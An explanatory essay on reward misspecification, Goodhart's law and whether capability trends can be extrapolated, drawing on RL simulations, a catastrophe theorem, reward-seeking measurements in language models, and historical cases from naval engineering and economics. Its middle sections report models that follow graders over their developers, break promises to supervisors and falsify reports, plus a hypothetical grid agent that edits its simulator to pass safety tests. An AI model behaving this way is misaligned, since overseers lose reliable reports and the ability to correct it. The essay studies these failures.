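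A car that stops on the ramp can raise the average speed. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 19 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If it merges, all 20 travel at 20 metres per second. If it stops, the other 19 travel at 25, and the average speed of all 20 rises to 23.75. Over a kilometre, those 19 cars save 10 seconds each, a total of 190 seconds. Once the stopped car is more than 190 seconds late, the average commute is longer than if it had merged.

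In the COVID simulation, the agent sets the level of social distancing, and one proxy includes health and economic costs but omits political ones. Larger networks tightened restrictions before hospitals began to fill. This kept intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but Pan and colleagues point out that strict rules without visible infections could cause unrest.

Proxies that measured the wrong thing caused a drop more often than proxies that gave the right things the wrong weights. Only one of the four proxies with wrong weights caused a drop as the networks grew. The other five replaced or omitted something that should have been measured, or covered only part of the road, and four of them caused a drop. Nine proxies are too few to establish a rule.

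The researchers also varied capability in other ways. In the Atari game, with a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, larger networks did not lower the true reward, but longer training made it rise and then fall. When they let the traffic agent control its acceleration more finely, the true reward fell while the proxy reward stayed about the same, so monitoring only the proxy would not have revealed the problem.

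These failures occurred despite a strong correlation between proxy and goal. In most of the simulations, the two were positively correlated early in training and at the end. Only the merging-cars simulation had a negative correlation.

Some of the "true" rewards are debatable, though. In the insulin simulation, the proxy is the patient's health risk and the true reward is based on the cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin. At the prices Pan and colleagues assumed, about 4,200 units of insulin cost as much as one emergency visit. Many patients would pay for the extra insulin to lower their risk, and would not call the result a failure.

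Pan and colleagues found the thresholds by training the larger networks, not by forecasting them, and concluded that extrapolating trends isn't enough to make AI systems safe. They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. Each of the three detectors they reported did little better than guessing, or worse than guessing, on at least one of five tests. For the merging cars, two detectors ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one only 53% and 55% of the time.

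### Following a fence

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains geometrically why the goal rises and then falls. Each policy is represented as a point in a space with many dimensions. The point's coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later steps given less weight. The points that policies can reach form a solid with flat faces. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of its coordinates, so every reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and maximizing it means going as far as possible in that direction within the solid.

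The same thing can happen in two dimensions. Imagine a walker in a field. The goal is to get as far north as possible, but the proxy is the distance north plus the distance east.

The walker starts one kilometre north and one kilometre east of the field's south-west corner and heads north-east, the direction that raises the proxy fastest. The walker then meets a long, straight fence that runs one kilometre south for every two kilometres east. Following it south-east still raises the proxy, because the walker gains two kilometres east for each kilometre lost to the south. The walk ends where this fence meets another one, ten kilometres east of the south-west corner.

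| Place | Distance east | Distance north (the goal) | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| First fence | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| End of the walk | 10 | 1 | 11 |

Until the walker reaches the fence, the goal rises by exactly half as much as the proxy. Measurements taken before then would fit a straight line perfectly and could not be used to predict the fence. After the walker turns, the goal falls back to its starting value while the proxy keeps rising.

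Not every fence makes the goal fall. If this one had run two kilometres north for every kilometre west, the walker would have met it at the same place but turned north-west, and the goal would have kept rising. A policy in a space with many dimensions meets one boundary after another, and each turn may lower the goal.

A tiny change in the proxy can also suddenly move the end point from a good result to a bad one. If the proxy counts each kilometre east as 0.49 kilometres, the walker turns north-west at the first fence and finishes six kilometres north, at the western edge of the field. If it counts each as 0.51, the walker turns south-east and finishes one kilometre north. This happens because the two end points have almost the same proxy score.

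Karwowski and colleagues keep the set of reachable behaviours fixed and let the policy optimize harder within it. In the simulations by Pan and colleagues, larger networks could also reach behaviours that smaller ones could not. Measurements of the behaviours that smaller networks can reach don't show what else larger networks can reach.

### When to stop, and what stopping costs

Although the fence is invisible in advance, the turn shows up in the proxy. In the field, the proxy rises by 1.41 for each kilometre walked toward the north-east, but only by 0.45 along the fence. Karwowski and colleagues use this slowdown to decide when to stop:

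1. Let θ be the largest angle that could separate the goal's direction from the proxy's. In the field, it is 45°.
2. Moving at an angle φ to the proxy's direction raises the proxy at cos φ times the fastest possible rate.
3. In the worst case, the goal's direction is on the far side of the proxy's, at an angle of φ + θ to the direction of movement. The goal then falls if φ + θ is more than 90°.
4. This is the same as saying that cos φ is less than sin θ. The policy should therefore stop once the proxy's rate of increase falls below sin θ times its fastest rate.

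Along the fence, the proxy rises at 32% of its fastest rate. This is below sin 45°, which is about 71%, so the rule stops the walker at the fence, where the goal is highest on the walk.

The rule doesn't require measuring the goal during training, but it does require knowing how wrong the proxy could be. If the true angle is larger than θ, the guarantee no longer holds. The rule also requires the frequencies of all the actions, and estimating them in a large environment may take a lot of computation and be inaccurate.

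Stopping can also sacrifice much of the goal. If the goal were to get as far east as possible, which is also 45° from the proxy, the rule would still stop the walker at four kilometres, even though following the fence would have led to ten. In tests, the rule prevented every decline but gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

The tests used grids, trees and randomly generated decision problems with up to 512 situations. The researchers drew the true rewards at random and made proxies by mixing in other random rewards. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward ended below an earlier peak. That figure is not a base rate for real proxies, because people don't choose real proxies at random and because it counts even tiny declines.

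### A theorem about catastrophe

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent so capable that it always achieves the best result its objective allows. The objective scores only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them, and the designer fixes it before the agent learns how its environment works.

Marklund and colleagues compare two agents that know nothing about the designer's wishes. The first also knows nothing about the world, like a robot with an untrained network, which falls over and lies there. The second knows the world perfectly and maximizes a random objective, perhaps rearranging everything in reach into a pattern that nobody wants. They call a result catastrophic if its average true reward is below a chosen threshold. The threshold lies between the two agents' results and can be no higher than the best that uninformed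 behaviour achieves.

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent and come from the same distribution, and that knowing what the agent could bring about gives no information about which outcomes are good. Under these conditions, an objective that avoids catastrophe must contain at least D/p bits of information about the true reward. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over the environments the agent might face, that a capable agent could bring it about, and p is the largest of these chances. D is a KL divergence that grows as good outcomes become rarer.

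A simplified version of the proof treats every outcome as either safe or unsafe:

1. Suppose one outcome in a million is safe. Sort all the outcomes at random into L boxes. Only one box will turn out to be open, meaning that the agent can bring about the outcomes in it. The designer doesn't know which one, so p = 1/L.
2. The agent picks the outcome in the open box that the objective ranks highest.
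3. For the agent to be safe half the time, the top-ranked outcome must be safe in half of the boxes on average.
4. Without any information, the designer would get only one box in a million right. Raising this to one half takes at least about 9 bits per box.
5. The boxes are independent, so information about one doesn't help with the others. The objective needs at least 9L bits in total.

A thousand boxes require only 9,000 bits, and a billion require about 1.1 gigabytes, which developers could plausibly supply. The requirement becomes impossible to meet only if good outcomes are much rarer than this or the agent can bring about far fewer of them.

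Marklund and colleagues argue that both are likely. For an agent that maintains a company's software, an outcome is the entire future record of requests, data and test results. Specifying one record might take terabytes, and a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of records. But D grows only logarithmically as safe outcomes become rarer. With the safety threshold at one half, D reaches a terabyte only if fewer than one outcome in 2^(16 trillion) is safe.

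Random or simple behaviour can be safe in the same world because it mostly accomplishes nothing. The theorem assumes rather than proves that uninformed behaviour does better than perfect pursuit of a random objective.

### How realistic are the theorem's assumptions?

The independence assumption is false in everyday life, since someone who learns that one blackout is bad can infer that most others are too. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups and every outcome in a group has the same reward. The amount of information required then depends on how reliably the agent can reach some outcome in a group.

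They argue that this is still an enormous amount, but this assumes that outcomes in the same group are attainable in the same environments. That isn't true of a group such as "the agent switches itself off and people carry on as before", because the agent could almost always reach some outcome in the group, even though each detailed outcome is very unlikely to be available. If the designer can recognize such a group, p is close to 1 and the minimum falls from billions of bits to about nine. An objective that ranked this group highest would be safe but useless, because the agent would always switch itself off. To get useful work safely, a designer would have to supply more information, but the theorem doesn't show how much.

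The theorem also ignores the probable relationship between what an agent can do and what is good. People have built locks, backups and laws that make many bad outcomes harder to bring about than good ones, but destroying something is often easier than building it.

Developers can also change an objective when it goes wrong. Marklund and colleagues imagine an agent that runs an energy grid and gets rewards for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent makes the sensors less sensitive, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. Once people notice this, they can forbid it. But they can't list every possible trick in advance, and a catastrophic one might leave no chance to correct the objective. As a possible solution, Marklund and colleagues suggest an agent that keeps updating its objective from human feedback. The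 theorem doesn't apply to such an agent.

Today's language models don't fit the assumptions well either. Developers train them for a limited time, then usually freeze their parameters and deploy them. A frozen model doesn't explicitly maximize anything, but the paper leaves open whether it could still behave as though it did.

Another theorem shows that however little information a designer can supply, some objective and some limited amount of optimization pressure give a better result than uninformed behaviour. The only condition is that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others.

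Together, the theorems describe a rise followed by a catastrophic fall, but they don't determine how much capability it takes to reach the peak or how steep the fall is. They therefore can't replace measurements of a particular system or be used to forecast when it will fail.

### Language models that follow the grader

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward seeking. A model hacks its reward if it gets a high score through actions its designers didn't intend. It seeks reward if it reasons about what will score well and acts accordingly. A model that avoids cheating only because the grader might notice is seeking reward without hacking it.

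Training scores can't always reveal reward seeking. A model that does what its developers want and one that does what the grader rewards get the same score whenever those behaviors are the same. Similarly, the hypotheses "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit every emerald examined so far but make different predictions about later ones.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow the grader's preferences or those of the company's leaders by changing what the models believed about the grader. They trained copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, for example, the grader rewards single quotation marks in code and the company's leaders prefer double ones. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If the copies then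 write code differently, the difference shows whose preference the model follows.

They applied this method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, company leaders and EU law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

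The increase was clear and nearly steady on two of the four main tests, but smaller and mixed on the other two. Højmark and colleagues had predicted an increase, because following the grader earns reward in almost any training task, but they hadn't predicted its size. Four checkpoints from one run are too few to distinguish a smooth increase from a sudden one.

They found a larger effect in a test of honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then faces a coding task that it can complete only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

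| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often after seeing documents that said the grader rewards finishing the task as it had before seeing any documents. When the documents said the grader rewards honesty, the rate dropped to 9%, which accounts for most of the difference between the two sets of documents. The checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed about the grader, and a second test, involving falsified reports, gave a similar result. But the honesty tests covered only two checkpoints, so they don't establish whether the change was gradual.

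Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models, which they had trained to please the grader, users and company leaders respectively. It mostly identified whom each model was trained to please, but in three of four tests it showed the user-pleasing model leaning slightly toward the grader. They attribute this to that model's training, since the original model already favoured the grader. Such a bias could affect the level of reward seeking at every checkpoint, but it doesn't easily explain an increase.

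The result may not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. The effect did not appear. Olmo and o3 differ in many ways, so this doesn't contradict the o3 measurements, but it is a good reason not to assume that every model follows the same trend.

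Training a model to hack rewards also made it follow the grader's preferences more. Højmark and colleagues tested this by looking at how models write lists in code. Switching the grader's preference changed the behaviour of the open model gpt-oss-120b by 33 percentage points. The change was 86 points for a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to hack rewards. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the change was 2 points in the original and 15 in the version trained to hack rewards. The training increased the effect in both models, but the size of the increase in one would have been a poor forecast for the other.

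Evidence about newer models also mostly suggests an increase. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 reasoned about graders more as training went on, without always putting this into words. They also cite METR's report that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model METR had tested in one of its setups. These reports come from different tests of differently trained models, so they can't be combined into one curve and extrapolated.

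Failures in language models can be hard to see. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that performance rarely collapses completely. Instead, a model learns to look good in evaluations without doing what its developers want.

### Forecasting which traits will spread

A steady process can look like a phase transition. Suppose one answer in a million shows some unwanted trait, and training doubles the odds of that trait every 100 steps:

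| Training step | Answers with the trait |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,500 | 3% |
| 2,000 | 51% |
| 2,500 | 97% |

A developer who checked 100 answers at step 1,000 would probably find no examples of the trait, yet it would appear in half of all answers by step 2,000. The logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line throughout, so with large enough samples, or a method for measuring very small probabilities, the developer could forecast long in advance that the trait would become common.

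This works only if the odds keep growing at the same rate, so developers need to know what determines that rate. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during training. The researchers report that experiments with several training setups and models support it.

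*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore whether more varied training makes reward seeking more likely to emerge. The rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more varied training has to be for that reasoning to take over. On logarithmic axes, the boundary between the conditions where it takes over and those where it doesn't is almost a straight line. If real models behave the same way, which the toy model can't establish, developers could locate the boundary in small experiments and extrapolate it to larger ones.

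Some effects of reinforcement learning seem predictable. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* reports a linear pattern in how training changes a model, across 13 models and 10 training methods. Extrapolating from early checkpoints achieved more than 96% of the reasoning performance of full training. But the training was meant to improve reasoning performance, and we can't tell from a forecast of it which other traits will spread.

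More training can also spread good traits. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of tests, including some outside the areas they had trained on. Whether behaviour gets better or worse with more training therefore depends on what developers reward, and the trend may change when they change the training tasks.

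Even a good theory of how traits spread needs an initial measurement of the trait. If the smallest traffic networks never stopped a car on the ramp, there were no measured odds of that behaviour to extrapolate from.

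## Arguments over trusting a trend without its mechanism

Nineteenth-century naval engineers could not measure a large ship's resistance before building it, and small models behaved differently from ships. Investigators had long towed models, but Scientific American Supplement's *Experimental Aid In The Design Of High Speed Steamships* credits the English engineer William Froude with making the results accurate for full-sized ships. Around 1870, Froude separated the causes of resistance and scaled each by its own rule.

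### Froude's ship models

A moving hull makes waves, and water also rubs along its surface. Suppose a planned ship is 125 metres long and will travel at 10 metres per second, and its model is 1/25 as long. The resistance from waves scales as follows:

1. In deep water, a wave's length is proportional to the square of its speed. A ship's waves keep pace with it, so at 10 metres per second they are about 64 metres long.
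2. For the model to make the same pattern, its waves must be 1/25 as long. The model must therefore travel at 1/5 of the ship's speed, because (1/5)² = 1/25.
3. The model's waves are also 1/25 as high, so they produce 1/25 of the pressure, on a hull with 1/625 of the area. The ship's wave resistance is therefore 25 × 625 = 25³ = 15,625 times the model's.

Friction follows a different rule. It depends on the Reynolds number, which is speed times length divided by the water's viscosity, and the ship's Reynolds number is 125 times the model's. By a formula that towing tanks adopted in 1957, the ship has only about half the friction that multiplying the model's by 15,625 would give. Froude therefore estimated the model's friction separately and subtracted it before scaling up the rest. He then added an estimate of the ship's own friction. With made-up figures, in newtons:

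| Resistance | Model | Ship, scaling everything by 25³ | Ship, by Froude's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waves | 12 | 187,500 | 187,500 |
| Friction | 28 | 437,500 | 219,000 |
| Total | 40 | 625,000 | 406,500 |

In the same water, a small model cannot match both a ship's Reynolds number and its waves at any single speed. A 1/25-scale model would have to travel at 25 times the ship's speed to match the Reynolds number, but at one-fifth of the ship's speed to match the waves. Terziev (2022), in *Scale effects and full scale ship hydrodynamics*, attributes scale effects to such mismatches between forces.

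Froude's method still involved some extrapolation from a trend. He had no theory of turbulent friction, so he towed planks up to about 15 metres long and extended the results to much longer ships. Scientific American's *Simple Explanation of Model Basin Methods* describes such friction estimates as reasonably accurate. Froude also assumed that all other resistance, including that from eddies, scales like wave resistance. *A geosim analysis of ship resistance decomposition and scale effects* (Terziev, 2019) calls this assumption incorrect. But Froude also checked the method at full scale by towing the warship HMS *Greyhound* in 1871.

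Understanding the mechanism helped Froude choose a better experiment. At the right speed, the model's waves were in the same regime as the ship's, so he didn't need to extend a curve for them.

### Haavelmo's car

In 1944 the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo gave a general account of why some relations survive changes and others don't. Using a term from his colleague Ragnar Frisch, he called a relation autonomous if it would still hold when other parts of the system changed.

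His example was a car on a flat, dry road. A driver could measure how the top speed depends on the position of the gas pedal and use the result to choose a speed. But this relation has little autonomy, because it could fail if any working part of the car changed. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have much more autonomy, because they apply to each part of the car whatever happens to the others.

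Haavelmo also distinguished a factor's potential influence from its influence in a particular set of data. Hills can greatly affect a car's speed, but measurements from a flat road won't show this, no matter how many are taken. He warned that economic data often look simpler than theory suggests. Researchers then drop the parts of the theory that seem unnecessary, though these may be the parts that would explain a later break.

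A relation with little autonomy can last a long time if nothing disturbs it. The length of a trend's record therefore depends partly on how much its surroundings have changed. Haavelmo offered no mechanical procedure for finding autonomous relations. He thought finding them took factual knowledge and good guesses about how the world works.

### Lucas on changes of policy

In the 1970s, economists fitted large systems of equations to past data and used them to compare possible government policies. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, accepted that these models made good short-term forecasts but argued that this was no evidence that they could predict the effects of a new policy. People's decisions depend on what they expect, and a new policy changes their expectations, so it also changes the equations that describe their decisions.

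One of his examples was a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. Suppose a machine costs $100 and loses 15% of its value each year, and the company's money costs 14% a year. The cost of using the machine for a year is the purchase price plus 14%, minus the machine's value at the end. If a credit will also be available next year, it lowers the price of new machines then, and so the value of used ones. Ignoring other taxes:

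| What the company expects | Purchase price plus 14% | Value after a year | Cost of one year's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit now or later | $114.00 | $85.00 | $29.00 |
| Permanent 10% credit | $102.60 | $76.50 | $26.10 |
| 10% credit this year only | $102.60 | $85.00 | $17.60 |

The temporary credit saves nearly four times as much as the permanent one, so it gives companies a much stronger reason to buy now. Lucas also considered a credit that comes and goes, averaging five years off and one year on. Switching it on would raise investment about 4.5 times as much as a forecast for a permanent credit implies, partly because companies delay purchases while waiting for it.

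Inflation is another example. Suppose companies mistake unexpected inflation for higher demand for their own products, and produce 0.5% more for each percentage point of surprise. If people expect 2% inflation, output is 1% above trend in years with 4%. An economist could find this relation in decades of data and recommend 4% inflation every year. But people would come to expect 4%, and the extra output would disappear.

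Lucas still thought economists could forecast the effects of a stable policy rule that the public understands, because people's expectations would then be predictable. His argument doesn't show how large the errors will be in a given case. Keynesian economists tested whether changes in policy had shifted people's behaviour enough to explain the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s, and mostly looked for other explanations.

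### Goodhart and Woodward on control

Goodhart's law came from a similar failure in monetary policy. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, describes Britain's troubled experience with an approach it adopted in 1971. Central banks in several countries were trying to control inflation by setting targets for the amount of money in the economy, and each country tended to choose the measure of money that had been most closely related to national income.

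By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures countries had chosen as targets. He calls the law a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation, without deeper analysis. He later explained that people have an incentive to change their behaviour to meet a target, and that the authorities have an incentive to overlook this so they can claim success.

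Selection probably explains part of what he saw. If a central bank picks the steadiest of several relations, that relation will usually look less steady afterwards, even if nobody acts on it. But selection alone would not make it less steady than the others.

*Two versions of Goodhart's Law* (2013) calls the original wording "obviously false" and gives hand-washing as a counterexample. Before governments began to encourage hand-washing, populations that washed their hands more had less disease. That relation should still hold afterward, because washing removes germs whatever people's reason for doing it.

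The philosopher James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) distinguishes causal relations from mere correlations by whether they are invariant, meaning that they continue to hold under some range of interventions. An intervention on one variable changes it without affecting the outcome in any other way. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one, so this relation isn't invariant. The pull of a spring is proportional to how far someone stretches it, and this relation is invariant until the stretch is large enough to deform the spring. A relation can therefore be causal without holding everywhere.

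Someone can forecast a trend without knowing its mechanism, as long as they leave it alone and its usual causes continue. A sailor can similarly trust a barometer without knowing anything about the atmosphere, provided nobody interferes with the needle. Optimizing a proxy is an intervention, so a long record of the proxy and the goal rising together is much weaker evidence that pushing the proxy up will raise the goal than that the two will keep rising together if left alone.

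### Reasons to trust the trend anyway

Mechanisms are useful only if people identify them correctly, and a forecast based on a detailed mechanism can fail at any step. If a forecast depends on five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only 33%.

Adding detail to a forecast can also make it more convincing while making it less likely. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be broken off. The second group gave probabilities about three times as high, although both events together can't be more likely than the break alone.

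A trend can also be steadier than any of its causes. Suppose growth is the sum of 25 equal and independent contributions. Their random ups and downs partly cancel, so the total fluctuates only a fifth as much, relative to its size, as each contribution does. If one contribution stops, growth slows by 4%. A forecaster who studied only one cause could predict a large change that would barely affect the total. This may partly explain why simple extrapolation did well in Farmer and Lafond's technology forecasts.

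But this protection requires the causes to add together. A car, by contrast, stops if it loses any one of its engine, fuel or tyres. A steady trend doesn't show whether its causes are interchangeable or all necessary, or whether they share a hidden dependence, such as the growing research budgets behind Moore's law. The main argument against relying on a trend alone is that its past values don't contain enough information to determine where it will stop.

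### The Christiano–Yudkowsky exchange

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI alignment researchers, debated the use of trends to forecast AI's effects on the world. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the background of their debate to Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected an AI revolution to be gradual, like the agricultural and industrial ones.

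In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), an edited chat, Christiano defended his earlier prediction that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly less capable one that is already very valuable. He expected competition and heavy investment to have used up the easy improvements by then, so that progress would come in small steps. He would therefore extend trends in AI performance to estimate when they cross the human level.

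Yudkowsky accepted that something always changes smoothly but denied that the consequences must. He wrote, "The real world is allowed to do discontinuous things to you anyways." In one of his examples, a nuclear chain reaction, a tiny change in the reactor makes a huge difference to its output because each generation of neutrons is a fixed multiple of the one before. If the reaction starts with a million neutrons, after 10,000 generations there are about 45 if the multiple is 0.999 and about 22 billion if it is 1.001.

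However, people who knew the mechanism could predict this break. Below the threshold, with a steady source of neutrons, the neutron count is proportional to 1/(1 − k), where k is the multiple, so its reciprocal falls to zero as k approaches 1. In 1942, as Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor layer by layer, Fermi plotted a reciprocal of this kind and forecast roughly which layer would start a self-sustaining reaction. Extrapolation works here if the forecaster plots the right quantity, but Yudkowsky had no equivalent quantity for AI. When Christiano asked whether a decisive advance would show up in curves of loss against model size, Yudkowsky replied that it might at first bring no big jump on existing tasks.

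They also disagreed about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Yudkowsky saw it as a break in the trend. Christiano attributed the fast progress to a change from individual programmers to a large, well-funded team, and expected a smoother curve if spending was taken into account. In a later discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano asked whether the arrival of neural networks would even be noticeable on a graph of chess programs' strength over time. But using a curve of progress against spending to make forecasts requires a forecast of spending. Yudkowsky replied that important inventions often come from neglected directions. The Wright brothers' aircraft, for example, accounted for a tiny part of all spending on transport.

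One reader objected that believers in smooth progress can explain away any jump by choosing a different set of technologies for comparison. The answer was that if abrupt jumps were common, they should also appear in the records for solar panels, rockets and semiconductors. Those records can show how often jumps happen, but they are less useful for predicting AI if it can improve itself, which solar panels can't.

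Christiano repeatedly asked Yudkowsky for bets, arguing that nobody should claim to have foreseen a surprise without having predicted it. Yudkowsky answered that both of them would forecast the near future by extending straight lines. He expected world output to stay on trend until AI abruptly ended the world. If so, near-term forecasts can't settle the dispute, because the two views differ only beyond the range of the data. Christiano's complaint is still fair, since a view that makes no distinctive early predictions gains no support from early trends, whether they hold or bend.

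Some of Christiano's own predictions can now be checked. He guessed that revenue from Codex, OpenAI's programming model, would start below $10 million a year and double each year. By Todd's figures, the combined revenue of leading AI companies has grown much faster than that. This measure covers more than Codex, but it suggests that Christiano was right to expect steady growth and far too cautious about its speed.

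He based another forecast on a mechanism, expecting competitors to erode the high markup on Nvidia's AI chips over the coming years. Instead, Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from about 65% to 75% over the next three years. Competition tends to reduce profits, but demand for the chips grew faster than competitors could respond.

### Steel on comparing mechanisms

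Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, offers a compromise in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about extrapolation in biology and social science. He suggests learning the mechanism in a system people can study, then comparing it with the mechanism in the target system only at the stages where the two are likely to differ in ways that matter.

His main example is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that grows on peanuts and grain. It readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice, so toxicologists needed to know which animal was the better guide to humans. Liver enzymes turn aflatoxin into a reactive substance that can damage DNA. Another enzyme can neutralize this substance first, and the mouse version is exceptionally effective. Human liver tissue is much less effective at neutralizing it, which makes the rat the better guide.

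Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks had objected to this kind of reasoning, and Steel calls their objection the extrapolator's circle. To show that rats resemble humans in the relevant ways, researchers must already know how the mechanism works in humans, in which case they don't need to study the rats.

Steel answers that researchers don't need to compare every stage, because past comparisons between species show where differences usually occur, and a late stage can stand in for earlier ones. If aflatoxin causes cancer only by damaging DNA, any earlier difference that matters must change the amount of damage, so researchers can compare the damage directly. They also need less similarity between species to conclude that aflatoxin causes some cancer in humans than to predict how many cases it will cause. This last point helps less with trends, since extending a trend usually means predicting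 an amount.

Researchers can still choose the wrong stage to compare. In 2006 six healthy volunteers in London became critically ill after receiving TGN1412, an experimental antibody, at 1/500 of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. The developers had found that the part of the immune-cell receptor the antibody binds to was identical in monkeys and humans. Later research showed that some immune cells carry the receptor in humans but not in monkeys, and these cells probably drove the reaction.

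Steel's method also requires some access to the target. Toxicologists can study human liver tissue without exposing people to the toxin, but AI developers can't examine any part of a model that doesn't exist yet. They can instead measure intermediate steps in successively larger models, as Liu and colleagues did with softmax scores, and check whether the mechanism has changed before extending the curve again.
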